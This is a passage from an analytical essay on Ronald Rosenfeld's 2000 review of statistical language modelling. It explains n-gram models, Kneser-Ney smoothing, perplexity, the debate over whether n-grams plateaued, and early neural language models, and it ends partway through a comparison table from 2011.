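# Rosenfeld's "Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling" and the n-gram plateau

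## What did Rosenfeld argue in 2000, and about what kind of model?

Ronald Rosenfeld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, published the nine-page review article *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling: Where Do We Go from Here?* in the engineering journal *Proceedings of the IEEE* in August 2000. It reviews attempts since 1980 to model language with statistics. Rosenfeld found that the simplest models were still the standard ones and that more text would soon stop improving them. He thought the way forward was to build in what people know about language.

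A language model is a probability distribution over sequences of words. It assigns each sequence a probability of occurring as a sentence. In *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, Chen and Goodman (1998) suggest that "hello" might have a probability of 0.01, since perhaps one spoken sentence in a hundred is "hello". "Asbestos gallops gallantly" has a probability close to zero, although it is grammatical.

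Such numbers are useful wherever a computer has to choose between possible wordings, as in translation, spelling correction or reading handwriting. Speech recognition came first, and most of the evidence in the review comes from it. A speech recogniser takes a sound signal A and looks for the sentence S that most probably gave rise to it. By Bayes' rule, that is the sentence with the largest value of

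P(A | S) × P(S)

An acoustic model supplies the first factor, which measures how well the sound fits the sentence, and the language model supplies the second. The second factor is needed to distinguish sentences that sound much alike, such as "I will be back soonish" and "I will be bassoon dish", an example from Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *N-gram Language Models*. Engineers score the transcript by its word error rate, which is the number of words wrong, missing or added, divided by the number of words spoken.

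### Predicting a word from the last one or two

Nobody can estimate the probability of a sentence by counting how often it occurs, because most sentences occur once or never. Modellers therefore break the sentence up with the chain rule of probability:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁ … wₖ₋₁)

This is exact, but it doesn't yet help much, since the last factor still depends on all the preceding words. An n-gram model approximates each factor by ignoring all but the previous n − 1 words. A bigram model (n = 2) predicts each word from the one before it, and a trigram model (n = 3) from the two before it.

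After that the work is mostly counting. Chen and Goodman give a toy example with a training text of three sentences, "John read Moby Dick", "Mary read a different book" and "She read a book by Cher". One sentence in three begins with "John". "Read" always follows "John", "a" follows "read" two times in three, "book" follows "a" half the time, and "book" ends the sentence half the time. Multiplying these gives "John read a book" a probability of 1/18, or about 0.06, under a bigram model. "Cher read a book" gets a probability of zero, because no training sentence begins with "Cher" and "read" never follows it. In a recogniser, the product P(A | S) × P(S) is then also zero, so the sentence can't be chosen however clear the sound is.

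To compare language models, researchers run them on a test text that they have kept out of the training data. The cross-entropy of a model is the average number of bits it needs per word of that text:

H = −(1/N) × log₂ P(test text), where N is the number of words in it

A lower H is better. Papers more often report perplexity, which is 2 to the power H. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 100 words has a perplexity of 100, or 6.64 bits per word, so perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. Jurafsky and Martin trained models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and got a perplexity of 962 with no context, 170 with a bigram model and 109 with a trigram model, which is 9.9, 7.4 and 6.8 bits per word. The first word of context lowers H by 2.5 bits and the second by about 0.6.

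Engineers want fewer errors, and perplexity is only a stand-in for that. In the review, Rosenfeld gave a rule of thumb that a 5% reduction in perplexity usually makes no practical difference, a 10 to 20% reduction is noteworthy and usually helps the application somewhat, and a reduction of 30% or more over a good baseline is significant and rare. He added that the literature has plenty of counterexamples in which perplexity fell but errors did not.

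### What to do about word sequences that never occurred

Zeros like the one for "Cher read a book" also occur with large training texts. Rosenfeld reported that after training on 38 million words of newspaper articles, a third of the trigrams in new articles from the same source had not appeared in the training text. The figure comes from his doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Statistical Language Modeling* (1994), which put it at 32% for a vocabulary of 20,000 words and 21% for one of 5,000. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows eight trillion different trigrams, so 38 million words of text can cover very few of them.

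Smoothing is the repair. It moves some probability from sequences that occurred in training to sequences that did not, so that none gets zero. There are many ways to do this, and when Chen and Goodman ran the main ones against each other, a variant of Kneser-Ney smoothing, a method by the German researchers Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney, beat all the rest. Write C(v w) for the number of times word w follows word v in the training text, and C(v) for the number of times v occurs. For word pairs, the interpolated Kneser-Ney estimate is

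P(w | v) = max(C(v w) − d, 0) / C(v) + λ(v) × Pcont(w)

The first term is the plain ratio of counts, less a small discount d on every pair. The discounts free some probability, and λ(v) is the total that they free after the word v:

λ(v) = d × (number of different words that follow v) / C(v)

The last piece, Pcont(w), fixes each word's share of that total:

Pcont(w) = (number of different words that precede w) / (number of different word pairs in the text)

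A discount of about 0.75 works well because it matches how much word-pair counts drop from one sample of text to another. Jurafsky and Martin cite a count by Church and Gale, who compared two samples of Associated Press news, each 22 million words long. Word pairs that occurred 4 times in the first sample occurred 3.23 times on average in the second. Pairs that occurred 3 times in the first averaged 2.24 in the second, and the drop stayed close to 0.75 for every count from 2 to 9.

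The share is the clever part, and Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, explains it with the words "Francisco" and "Tuesday". Suppose "on" occurs 20 times in the training text, with 8 different words after it. With d = 0.75, λ(on) is 0.75 × 8 / 20 = 0.30, so the formula sets aside 30% of the probability after "on". Neither "on Francisco" nor "on Tuesday" occurs. "Francisco" occurs 100 times in all, but only ever after "San". "Tuesday" occurs 50 times, after 40 different words. The text has 10,000 different word pairs. Then

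P(Francisco | on) = 0.30 × 1 / 10,000 = 0.00003

P(Tuesday | on) = 0.30 × 40 / 10,000 = 0.0012

Distributing the 30% in proportion to raw frequency would make "Francisco" twice as likely as "Tuesday" after "on". Kneser-Ney makes it forty times less likely, which is surely closer to the truth. But the formula uses only counts, so it would work just as well on any other stream of symbols with the same lopsided counts.

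### The argument of the review

Rosenfeld wrote that language models had improved dramatically over the previous twenty years wherever more text came online, but that the improvement was levelling off. He had no doubt that online text would keep growing exponentially, yet he thought the quality of "currently used" models was "not likely to improve by a significant factor" as a result. He cited an informal estimate from IBM, whose speech group had pioneered much of the field, that bigram models effectively saturate within several hundred million words of training text and that trigram models would probably saturate within a few billion. He added that researchers in several domains already had that much text.

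Some ceiling of this kind has to exist. As the training text grows, the counts settle towards the true frequencies with which words follow a given pair of words, and after that more text changes very little. The remaining uncertainty comes from having to predict the next word from only the last two. A model with a longer window, or a different design, has a different ceiling. By writing "currently used", Rosenfeld limited his forecast to the models then in use, and he made no forecast about what text could do for other kinds.

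The numbers are weakly supported. Rosenfeld gave no reference for the IBM estimate, showed no curve, and did not define how flat a curve must be to count as saturated. His own review also shows that text was still scarce for casual speech, where recognisers did worst, so saturation there was a long way off. Switchboard, the standard collection of recorded telephone conversations, had about 2.5 million words. He cited an estimate that another million words of it would help more than 30 million words from other sources would.

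The review lists several models with lower perplexity than a trigram baseline, so Rosenfeld was not claiming that nothing beats n-grams. He also thought it likely that some decision trees, which predict a word through a series of yes-or-no questions about the preceding words, would do much better than n-grams, but finding them was difficult. In *A maximum entropy approach to adaptive statistical language modelling* (Rosenfeld, 1996), he had called n-grams "surprisingly difficult to improve on", and his claim in 2000 was about as strong.

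Rosenfeld objected that the best models had little to do with language. N-grams, he wrote, take no advantage of the fact that their material is language; it could as well be a string of arbitrary symbols. His 1996 paper gives an example. Much the same words are likely to follow "gold prices fell to" and "gold prices fell yesterday to", but a trigram model conditions on "fell to" in the first and "yesterday to" in the second, and treats the two as unrelated. *Exploiting Latent Semantic Information in Statistical Language Modeling* (Bellegarda, 2000), which follows Rosenfeld's article in the same issue, uses the example "stocks, as a result of the announcement, sharply fell". An n-gram model would need n = 9 to connect "fell" with "stocks" there. Bellegarda, who worked at Apple, wrote that n-gram performance had "essentially reached a plateau", in large part because of this short reach.

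Rosenfeld suggested that n-grams may have "succeeded too well", discouraging work on models that used more knowledge of language. He quoted Frederick Jelinek, the leading advocate of the statistical approach, who had told a workshop in 1995 that researchers must "put language back into language modeling". The few attempts to do so had mostly had only modest success.

Rosenfeld concluded from experiments with people that language models had room for improvement. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had asked people to guess the next letter of a text in order to estimate how predictable English is. IBM and others later used similar games to find out where language models fall short. Rosenfeld wrote that these experiments commonly found that people improve on a model "easily, routinely and substantially". His 1996 paper describes an IBM game in which people guessed the next word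 of a document with all the earlier text in front of them. In 40% of the cases where they outdid a trigram model, the right word or a related one had already appeared in the document.

The most detailed of the studies he cited supports him only in part. Brill, Florian and colleagues (1998), in *Beyond N-Grams*, gave four people a speech recogniser's ten best guesses for each of 225 utterances and let them pick one or write their own. They cut the word error rate substantially on *Wall Street Journal* material, from 13.2% to 9.2%, but only from 43.9% to 41.0% on telephone conversations. They had only the text to go on, and when over 40% of the words are wrong, the context isn't much of a guide. The knowledge they used wasn't especially deep either. By far the most common kind, and the most useful, was knowing how to choose between little words such as "in" and "and", or "than" and "that".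 They did use knowledge of the world in about a fifth of the *Wall Street Journal* cases.

### Putting human knowledge in

Rosenfeld's remedy was to "inject human knowledge of language into the process", and he worked it out on one problem, grouping words into classes. If a program groups "Tuesday" with "Monday", it can use the counts for one to help predict the other. Programs already formed such classes automatically from text, and the review prints a few of the results. One class contains "committee", "commission", "panel", "subcommittee" and "wonk". Another puts "attorney" and "surgeon" with "Rukeyser" and "Rickey". The misfits are often rare words, which have the most to gain from being in a class but appear too seldom to be placed reliably.

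Rosenfeld proposed two remedies. One was interactive modelling, in which a person works with the program, deciding borderline cases and overruling it where necessary. For example, the person can group "Tuesday" with the other weekdays even if the word never occurs in the training text.

The other was to encode the knowledge as a Bayesian prior, a probability that the modeller assigns before looking at the data and then revises in light of it. Rosenfeld preferred this because human knowledge is "often overstated, and sometimes wrong". His thesis had already listed experts' unreliable intuitions among the reasons to prefer statistical models. With a prior, an expert's belief that the weekdays belong together has the most influence where text is scarce, and enough text can override it. For example, many occurrences of "Thank God It's Friday" might separate "Friday" from the other weekdays. For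 a fuller version, he imagined a measure of distance between words and phrases, a probabilistic form of WordNet (a hand-built database of word meanings), and Bayesian versions of grammars that linguists had written by hand. He said all this had "yet to be seriously attempted".

Rosenfeld's diagnosis does not establish his remedy, which is for people to supply the missing knowledge. If trigram models do saturate, and people do better because they know things the models lack, then a better model must contain more knowledge. But some other kind of model might extract that knowledge from the same text, and Rosenfeld gave no argument against this. In fact, one of the three research directions he singled out as promising does this.

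That direction is dimensionality reduction. Rosenfeld observed that most language models treat a vocabulary as a very large set of unrelated entries, in which BANK is no closer to LOAN, or even to BANKS, than it is to BRAZIL. But words have a great deal of structure among them, and he thought the "true" dimension of the vocabulary was quite low. He had in mind Bellegarda's use of latent semantic analysis, which starts with an enormous table of how often each word occurs in each document. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix operation, then compresses the table to something like 100 to 150 dimensions, so that every word and every document becomes a vector, a short list of numbers. Words that occur in the same sort of documents get similar vectors, without anyone specifying which words are related. The method ignores word order completely, so Bellegarda combined it with an n-gram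 model, which supplied the local order.

Dependency models, another of the three, keep closer to linguistics. In a dependency grammar every word of a sentence except one depends on some other word, its head. A dependency model predicts each word from a few words to which the grammar links it, wherever they stand, and no longer from its immediate neighbours. In Bellegarda's sentence about the announcement "stocks" and "fell" become neighbours again. Since nobody hands the computer the grammatical structure, a parser has to propose the likeliest structures D for a sentence S, and the model adds up over them:

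P(S) ≈ sum over D of P(D) × P(S | D)

The weak spot, as Bellegarda noted, is that everything hangs on the parser giving the correct structure a high probability.

The remaining direction was Rosenfeld's own, the whole-sentence model. The chain rule is harmless as mathematics, he argued, but it had narrowed the whole field to predicting single words. Some properties belong to a sentence as a whole and are awkward to express one word at a time, such as whether it makes sense, whether it parses, or simply how long it is. He and his colleagues therefore proposed to score the sentence in one go:

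P(S) = (1/Z) × P₀(S) × exp(λ₁f₁(S) + … + λₖfₖ(S))

Here P₀ is a starting model, for instance an n-gram model. Each f measures some property of the sentence, each λ is a weight learned in training, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A linguist could add any property of a sentence as another f, so the model was well suited to incorporating human knowledge. But training requires drawing large samples of sentences from the model, which is hard to do efficiently.

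Rosenfeld called the choice of these three his "subjective opinion". The list does not include neural language models, which also turn words into vectors but train a neural network to predict the next word from them. None of the 83 references in the preprint is to such a model. The word "neural" occurs there once, in the name of a conference where other researchers had presented a variant of the n-gram. Yet Rosenfeld had thanked Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, in the acknowledgements of his thesis as his mentor of many years.

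## Was the n-gram plateau real?

The word "plateau" can mean that no other kind of model did better than n-grams, or that n-grams themselves had stopped improving as the training text grew. Several rivals did have lower perplexity than trigrams, sometimes much lower, but few were worth the extra resources they needed in a working speech recogniser. N-grams also kept improving with more training text long after 2000, though slowly.

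### What the rivals achieved

When Rosenfeld called n-grams hard to improve on, he cited Jelinek, who was already struggling with the problem in a 1991 paper titled *Up from Trigrams*. IBM's work on decision trees illustrates the difficulty. The first tree could use questions about any of the previous 20 words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of that length and far more possible questions about them, so the program took the most informative question it could find at each step. According to Rosenfeld's review, training took many months and the tree's perplexity was 4% below that of a trigram baseline, which by his rule of thumb makes no practical difference. Averaging its predictions with the trigram model's lowered perplexity by another 9%. A second attempt, with a much smaller choice of questions, was also disappointing, and researchers largely abandoned the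 approach.

Rosenfeld's own maximum entropy model did much better. It gives the probability of the next word w after the preceding text h as

P(w | h) = (1/Z(h)) × exp(λ₁f₁(h, w) + … + λₖfₖ(h, w))

Each f is a feature, usually equal to 1 if some condition holds and 0 if not. One feature might be 1 when h ends in "the" and w is "bank". Another might be 1 when "loan" occurs anywhere earlier in the document and w is "bank". The weights λ and the divisor Z work as they do in the whole-sentence model, except that Z must be recalculated for every h. Training adjusts the weights until each feature's expected frequency under the model matches its frequency in the training text. Many probability distributions satisfy these conditions, and the method picks the flattest, the one with the highest entropy, to avoid assuming anything further. An n-gram model that used "loan" as well as the last two words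 would have to divide its counts into ever smaller groups, whereas this method can use the whole training text for every feature.

In a word trigger pair, such as "loan" and "bank", the occurrence of the first word changes the probability of the second. Rosenfeld used a program to search 400 million possible pairs and keep those in which the first word was most informative about the second when it occurred too far back for a trigram to use. The best triggers for "harvest" included "crop", "corn" and "soybean", but for 68% of words, the best trigger was the word itself.

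A much simpler device, the cache, exploits the same tendency. It keeps a record of the words in the current document and makes them more probable for the rest of it. Rosenfeld tried his models with and without caches, on *Wall Street Journal* text, and got these perplexities:

| Training text | Trigram | Trigram and caches | Trigram, caches and maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | 269 | 193 (−28%) | 163 (−39%) |
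| 5 million words | 173 | 133 (−23%) | 108 (−38%) |
| 38 million words | 105 | 88 (−17%) | 71 (−32%) |

The review quotes the 39% result from the smallest training text, and caches alone account for most of it. Still, the maximum entropy model had 16 to 19% lower perplexity than a trigram model with caches, so caching doesn't explain all of the improvement. In a speech recogniser, the full model lowered the word error rate from 19.9% to 17.9%. The rate fell to 17.1%, a relative cut of 14%, when the recogniser received the correct transcript after every sentence. Training on the 38 million words took more than 200 days on a workstation of the time, even though Rosenfeld had left out the rarer n-grams to reduce the computation.

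He also tried putting some human knowledge into this model. He grouped words by their stems because he thought "accuse", "accused" and "accusing" should act as triggers for one another. He had a "strong conviction" that some such grouping had to be correct. With 300,000 words of training text, the groups lowered perplexity by 2% compared with single words. With 5 million words, they raised it very slightly, and he found no satisfactory explanation. This is only one experiment, but it gives little support to the remedy he proposed four years later.

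Reports differ on how much latent semantic analysis helps. Rosenfeld reports that Bellegarda's method lowered perplexity by 30% from a trigram baseline, and that a later version made 16% fewer recognition errors. Goodman gives figures of about 20% lower perplexity and 9% fewer errors, against a trigram model trained on 42 million words. He wanted to see the method compared with a cache, since both infer a document's topic from the words already in it.

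Models that use a parser came closest to what Rosenfeld and Jelinek wanted. Ciprian Chelba and Jelinek built the first successful one in 1998, with a perplexity 11% below their trigram baseline, and in 2001 Eugene Charniak reached 24%. Grammar also did well in narrow domains. A system for air travel enquiries used a grammar to cut each utterance into fragments, ran a trigram model over the fragment types, and made 15% fewer errors. On telephone conversations, grammar reduced errors by 1%, which Rosenfeld called encouraging.

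Goodman suspected that methods needing less computation could provide part of a parser's benefit, and he and Chelba tested this. Mixing the parser-based model with a trigram model that had a cache reduced perplexity by 8.8%. Mixing it with a model of nearly the same perplexity that used automatically formed word classes reduced perplexity by only 5.3%. So the classes already provided roughly 40% of what the parser added, though Goodman admits that the method is crude. He interpreted the result pessimistically, while Chelba interpreted it optimistically.

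### Goodman's audit

All these percentages come from different baselines and different training texts, and hardly anyone had tried the methods together. Goodman, who worked at Microsoft Research, set out to do this for most of the promising techniques since 1987. His combined model used

- Kneser-Ney smoothing;
- 5-grams in place of trigrams;
- skipping, which ignores a word of the context, so that "show Stan a good time" helps to predict the last word of "show John a good time";
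- automatically formed word classes;
- caches;
- sentence mixtures, which train a separate model for each type of sentence, such as market reports or general news, and weight them by how well they fit.

Goodman compared the combined model with a trigram model that used Katz smoothing, an older and very common method, and kept even the rarest trigrams. On 100,000 words of business news, the combined model's perplexity was 50% lower, which is a reduction in entropy of exactly one bit, hence the title *A Bit of Progress*. On 284 million words it was 41% lower, or 38% without punctuation. Goodman thought these were the largest reductions reported against a fair baseline, and by Rosenfeld's rule of thumb they are very significant.

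The effect on speech recognition was much smaller. For about 600 utterances, the model chose among a recogniser's 100 best guesses, and the word error rate fell by 8.9% in relative terms. The set-up limited the possible gain, since the recogniser's first guesses had an error rate of 10.1% and even a perfect choice from the lists would have left 5.2%. Goodman also had to leave out the caches, because a cache filled with a recogniser's output repeats the recogniser's mistakes. Users could prevent that by correcting every sentence as they went, but they don't like doing so.

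The combined model would have been very roughly 32 times the size of a standard trigram model. Moving to 5-grams at least doubles the size, word classes multiply it by nearly four, and sentence mixtures and skipping together multiply it by about another four. Goodman stored only the counts the test text would need, so he never built the full model.

Goodman's conclusion, which he labels a cynical diatribe, has the heading "All hope abandon, ye who enter here" and argues that practical reductions in word error rate are hopeless. Researchers knew how to beat trigrams, he writes, but trigrams were still the standard because no improvement justified the extra resources it needed. Commercial recognisers stored trigrams in compact structures that sped up the search for the right sentence, and most of the cleverer models did not fit into these. Many recognisers also discarded rare n-grams to save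 space, after which the choice of smoothing no longer mattered. He cites a German group that had cut errors by 12% with a model that was four times as large and needed 32 times the computing time. He thought that letting the recogniser search a little more widely would probably have cut errors as much with fewer resources.

Goodman also accused the field of creating "the illusion of progress without the substance". He said a typical paper pointed out that trigrams use only the previous two words, proposed a model that used more context, and compared it with a plain trigram model. Such papers rarely tried a well-smoothed 5-gram, the obvious way to use more context, or a trigram with a cache. He added that some new models were effectively caches, since the most useful triggers are words that predict their own recurrence. His own results support him where training text is scarce, because most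 of the gain there came from caching, which did not reduce recognition errors. On the largest text, the biggest single gain came from 5-grams with Kneser-Ney smoothing.

Goodman's other complaint was about perplexity itself. Reducing perplexity from 100 to 90 is a 10% drop, but it lowers the bits per word by only 2%, from 6.64 to 6.49. Goodman thought that recognition errors fall in proportion to bits per word. For example, if someone adds x% of the test text to the training text, a powerful enough model will need almost no bits for that part and will recognise it perfectly, so bits and errors will both fall by x%.

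He had little evidence beyond this argument and an earlier set of experiments in which errors rose in a straight line with bits. But his rule fits the two largest results quite well. Rosenfeld's perplexity fell from 105 to 71, a drop of 32%, or 8% in bits, and errors fell by 10 to 14%. If Goodman's baseline had a perplexity of about 100, his 38% reduction in perplexity would be about 10% in bits, and errors fell by 8.9%. Rosenfeld preferred another rule, that the error rate changes roughly with the square root of perplexity. It predicts cuts of 18% and 21%, which are too large in both cases, although the missing caches explain part of Goodman's shortfall.

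Goodman applied the same arithmetic to models of whole sentences, which Rosenfeld had recommended. He supposed that a feature showing whether a sentence can be parsed was worth an entire bit per sentence. In a sentence of 20 words, that is 0.05 bits per word, a small gain for a complicated model. He added in a footnote, "Of course, we are pessimistic about almost everything," but he saw some hope in compressing models, adapting them to new subjects, finding new uses for them and basic research.

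The gains from the separate techniques summed to 0.9 bits, and combining the techniques gave about 0.8, so improvement was still possible in 2001. I would therefore not read the audit as evidence of a ceiling. Goodman showed that the improvement was a poor tradeoff for speech recognition on the computers of the day, but such tradeoffs change as memory gets cheaper.

### Did n-grams stop gaining from more text?

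If trigram models had been close to saturation, each doubling of the training text should have lowered their cross-entropy by noticeably less than the one before. Rosenfeld's trigram results show little sign of this up to 38 million words. Between 1 and 5 million words, perplexity fell from 269 to 173, which is a drop in cross-entropy of 0.27 bits per doubling. Between 5 and 38 million, perplexity fell to 105, or 0.25 bits per doubling. More text also helped about as much as better methods, since a plain trigram model trained on 38 million words had slightly lower perplexity than the best model Rosenfeld could build from 5 million.

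This is consistent with the informal IBM estimate that trigrams would saturate at a few billion words, about a hundred times as much text. But the estimate covers only bigrams and trigrams, and a modeller whose trigrams are saturated can use longer n-grams. Goodman tried every n from 1 to 10, and then 20. With 100,000 words of training text, n-grams longer than trigrams brought no improvement. With 284 million words, going from 4-grams to 5-grams saved 0.06 bits, 6-grams saved another 0.02 and 7-grams another 0.01, after which the gains stopped. So the useful length of an n-gram grows with the amount of text, and Goodman's limit of 5 to 7 words applies to the amount he had.

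Researchers soon had far more training text, and the main tests came from machine translation. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), Brants, Popat and colleagues at Google trained n-gram models on nearly 2 trillion tokens (words and punctuation marks), several hundred times the amount at which trigrams were supposed to saturate. The translations kept improving as the training text grew. Franz Och, one of the team, had already shown this in a 2005 talk.

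Brants and colleagues measured their results with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a machine's translation shares with a human one. Unlike perplexity, BLEU tests the whole translation system, whose other parts can hide or magnify an improvement in the language model. At this scale they also used a form of smoothing that takes very little compute but produces scores that do not sum to one, so the scores are not true probabilities and have no proper perplexity.

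Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen (2014), in *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl*, provide both measures. They took text from a public archive of billions of web pages and removed repeated lines, which made up about 80% of the English. They then built a 5-gram model with full Kneser-Ney smoothing from the remaining 975 billion tokens of English. Its perplexity on news articles was 58.6, compared with 93.8 for a mixture of models trained on smaller but cleaner collections, a reduction of 38%, or 0.68 bits.

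In French, by contrast, the web model did worse. It was trained on 49 billion tokens and had a perplexity of 65.8, against 62.0 for the cleaner collections. A smaller amount of relevant text can be more useful than a larger amount of less relevant text, as Rosenfeld had found in 1996. His trigram model trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* had a perplexity of 206 on Associated Press stories, while one trained on 5 million words of Associated Press stories had a perplexity of 170. A curve can therefore flatten because the added text is less relevant, even when the model could still learn from more relevant text.

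When Buck and colleagues added their models to good translation systems, BLEU rose by between 0.5 points (English to German) and 1.4 points (English to Hindi). These gains are modest for so much text. Hindi to English translation, which used the enormous English model, rose from 15.3 to 16.2.

Their most useful experiment for judging the IBM estimate is on translation from English to Spanish, where they varied the amount of web text. Their Spanish text has about 18 tokens a line, so the samples ran from roughly 0.9 billion to 23 billion tokens and passed through the region where trigrams were supposed to saturate. These are the gains in BLEU over a system without the web text:

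| Web text added | Approximate tokens | Gain on 2012 test | Gain on 2013 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million lines | 0.9 billion | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 200 million lines | 3.6 billion | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 800 million lines | 14 billion | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion lines | 23 billion | 1.9 | 1.1 |

More than half of the gain on the 2012 test came after the first 3.6 billion tokens, compared with less than a fifth on the 2013 test. Buck and colleagues warn that some test sentences may also occur in the web text, which would inflate the scores. The 2012 test had had more time to appear on the web, so I would trust the 2013 figures more, and they look much like saturation.

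Whether such a curve counts as a plateau depends partly on its horizontal axis. Translation researchers had generally found that each doubling of the training text raised the score by a similar amount, or by less if the new text was of a different kind. The curve is therefore a straight line when plotted against the number of doublings, but it flattens very quickly when plotted against the number of words. Going from 1 to 2 trillion words raises the score no more than going from 1 to 2 billion did. Rosenfeld expected online text to grow exponentially, so plotting against doublings is the fairer test of his forecast. By that test, n-grams as a family had not saturated, though the gains were small.

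There was probably still something to learn because even a trillion words is not enough to measure how often most 5-grams occur. The 975 billion English tokens contain 62 billion different trigrams, an average of about 16 occurrences each, and 264 billion different 5-grams, an average of fewer than 4. Most 5-grams must be rarer still, since a few common phrases make up much of the total. None of these experiments tested trigrams alone, so the IBM estimate may well have been right about them.

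Larger n-gram models had also become more practical. Goodman had considered 5-grams too bulky for most practical recognisers, but by 2014 Buck and colleagues' baseline translation systems all used them. Training a model on 535 billion tokens took 8.2 days on one machine. But the finished English model filled 5.6 terabytes, so the largest n-gram models were still awkward to use.

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) removed the limit on n. Their program finds the longest stretch of the preceding text that also occurs in its training text, and predicts from what came next there. Its best guess matched the actual next token 47% of the time, against 29% for a 5-gram model. This result doesn't test whether trigrams saturate, but it does show that context far beyond Goodman's 5 to 7 words becomes useful when the collection is large enough to contain long matches. Agreement on the best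 guess is also an easier test than perplexity. If the longest match occurs only once, the program gives all the probability to the word that followed it, so its perplexity becomes infinite if any other word comes next. When the training text contains no long match, as with a newly worded sentence, the program has to fall back on shorter fragments, like any other n-gram model.

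## How did neural networks get past n-grams?

Two groups published neural language models in 2000, the year of Rosenfeld's review. At Carnegie Mellon, Rosenfeld's own university, Wei Xu and Alexander Rudnicky reported in *Can Artificial Neural Networks Learn Language Models?* that their network did better than standard statistical models. It took only one word as input, so it could learn little more than a bigram model can. In Montreal, Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent built the design that later work followed. They presented it at a conference in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2000), and Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) expanded the paper into a journal article with the same title.

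### Words as learned vectors

Suppose the training text contains "The cat is walking in the bedroom". This should make "A dog was running in a room" more likely too, but an n-gram model learns almost nothing about the second sentence from the first, because they have no two consecutive words in common. Automatically formed word classes help a little. The Montreal network instead gives every word a vector, so words can be similar to any degree and in several respects at once.

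The network predicts a word in four steps. It first looks up the vectors of the previous n − 1 words, each a list of 30 to 100 numbers, and joins them end to end into one long vector x. A hidden layer then computes

a = tanh(d + Hx)

where H and d contain learned numbers, called weights, and tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. Next, the network computes a score for every word in the vocabulary:

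y = b + Wx + Ua

Here b, W and U are more weights. Finally, a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

P(w | previous words) = exp(y_w) / (sum of exp(y_v) over every word v in the vocabulary)

The vectors and weights usually start out random. After each word of the training text, the training program calculates how a small change in each number would affect the probability of the actual next word, then shifts all the numbers slightly to raise that probability. Words that help predict the same next words, such as "cat" and "dog", end up with similar vectors. Because a small change in a vector changes the probabilities only slightly, what the network learns from a sentence about cats also applies, a little more weakly, to dogs.

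This design also avoids the explosion in the number of possible word sequences. One of the 2003 networks had a vocabulary of 17,964 words and used five words of context. About 3 × 10²⁵ sequences of six such words are possible, but the network learns only about 12 million numbers, and each extra word of context adds a fixed number more.

The experiments of 2000 suggest that the learned vectors were responsible for most of the improvement. Bengio and colleagues trained their models on 800,000 words of the Brown corpus, a collection of American English prose. Their trigram baseline had a perplexity of 348. One network used fixed vectors computed by singular value decomposition, much as in the latent semantic analysis that Rosenfeld had recommended, and had a perplexity of 345.8. When training could also adjust the vectors, perplexity fell to 265. Removing the hidden layer raised it only to 275.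 A variant of the network with one word of context reached 302, well below the trigram model, which uses two.

### A promising result at a high price

Goodman, who had complained about weak baselines, got the data from Montreal and ran his own models on it:

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Trigram baseline of the Montreal group | 348 |
| Trigram with Kneser-Ney smoothing | 316 |
| 6-gram with word classes and Kneser-Ney smoothing | 271 |
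| Best neural network, mixed with the baseline trigram | 258 |
| Goodman's best n-gram combination, without a cache | 254.6 |

Giving the baseline trigram model good smoothing removes about a third of the network's advantage, measured in bits. With word classes and several other techniques, n-grams did as well as the network. Goodman still thought the network's results "really are very good". The network was simple and had relied on a poor trigram model for rare events, so he expected a better trigram model to improve it significantly. Though he was pessimistic about nearly everything else, he called neural networks "a very promising area of research".

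The 2003 article used stronger baselines. On the Brown corpus, the best network had a perplexity of 252, against 312 for the best n-gram model, a reduction of 19%. That n-gram model used word classes, but Goodman had gained much more from classes on the same corpus, so the 19% probably overstates the network's advantage. On 14 million words of Associated Press news, the network reached 109 and a Kneser-Ney 5-gram model 117, a reduction of only 7%. The gain was 0.31 bits per word on the Brown corpus and 0.10 on the larger news corpus. A sceptic could reasonably have seen neural networks as another of the many techniques whose benefits shrink as the training text grows.

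Bengio and colleagues trained the larger network for three weeks on 40 processors of a cluster of 1.2 GHz Athlon machines, which would have taken one processor more than two years. In that time the network went through the text only five times, and they saw no sign of overfitting, which is when a model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse on new text. The conference paper had already reported that networks trained on the larger texts "still under-fit", meaning they had not yet captured all they could.

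The last two steps took nearly all of the computation, 99.7% by the group's estimate, because the network has to score the entire vocabulary before it can compute the probability of any word. An n-gram model can look up one word's probability without considering the others. The group soon found a way to train a variant of the network about 100 times faster by scoring only a sample of the words at each step.

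Like Rosenfeld, the Montreal group wanted to add linguistic knowledge. In their conference paper, they called it "a very important area" for improvement and suggested using WordNet, grammatical categories and the structure of words. They tried only once to start training with informed vectors, which they computed by singular value decomposition. This lowered perplexity by less than 0.3% compared with random initial vectors. But the informed vectors came from word counts, so the result doesn't show whether a linguist's knowledge would have helped.

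### Networks with a memory

The Montreal network still looked at a fixed window of words. In 2010 Tomáš Mikolov, a doctoral student at Brno University of Technology, introduced a recurrent language model, which has no such window. Its hidden layer s(t) depends on the current word w(t) and on its own previous state:

s(t) = f(U w(t) + W s(t − 1))

The function f maps each value into the range from 0 to 1, and the model computes the next word's probabilities from s(t). Without the term W s(t − 1), this would be a neural bigram model. That term lets information about an early word pass from state to state through the rest of the text, although in practice the information fades after several words.

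In *Empirical Evaluation and Combination of Advanced Language Modeling Techniques* (2011), Mikolov, Deoras and colleagues repeated Goodman's exercise with models from the following decade. They used the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of *Wall Street Journal* text with 930,000 words for training, and obtained many of the results from the models' developers.

| Model | Perplexity alone | Mixed with the 5-gram |
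|---|---|---|
| 5-gram with Kneser-Ney smoothing | 141.2 | |
| Maximum entropy, 5-gram features | 142.1 | 138.7 |
| Parser-based model | 146.1 | 125.5 |
| Network of the Montreal type | 140.2 | 116.7 |
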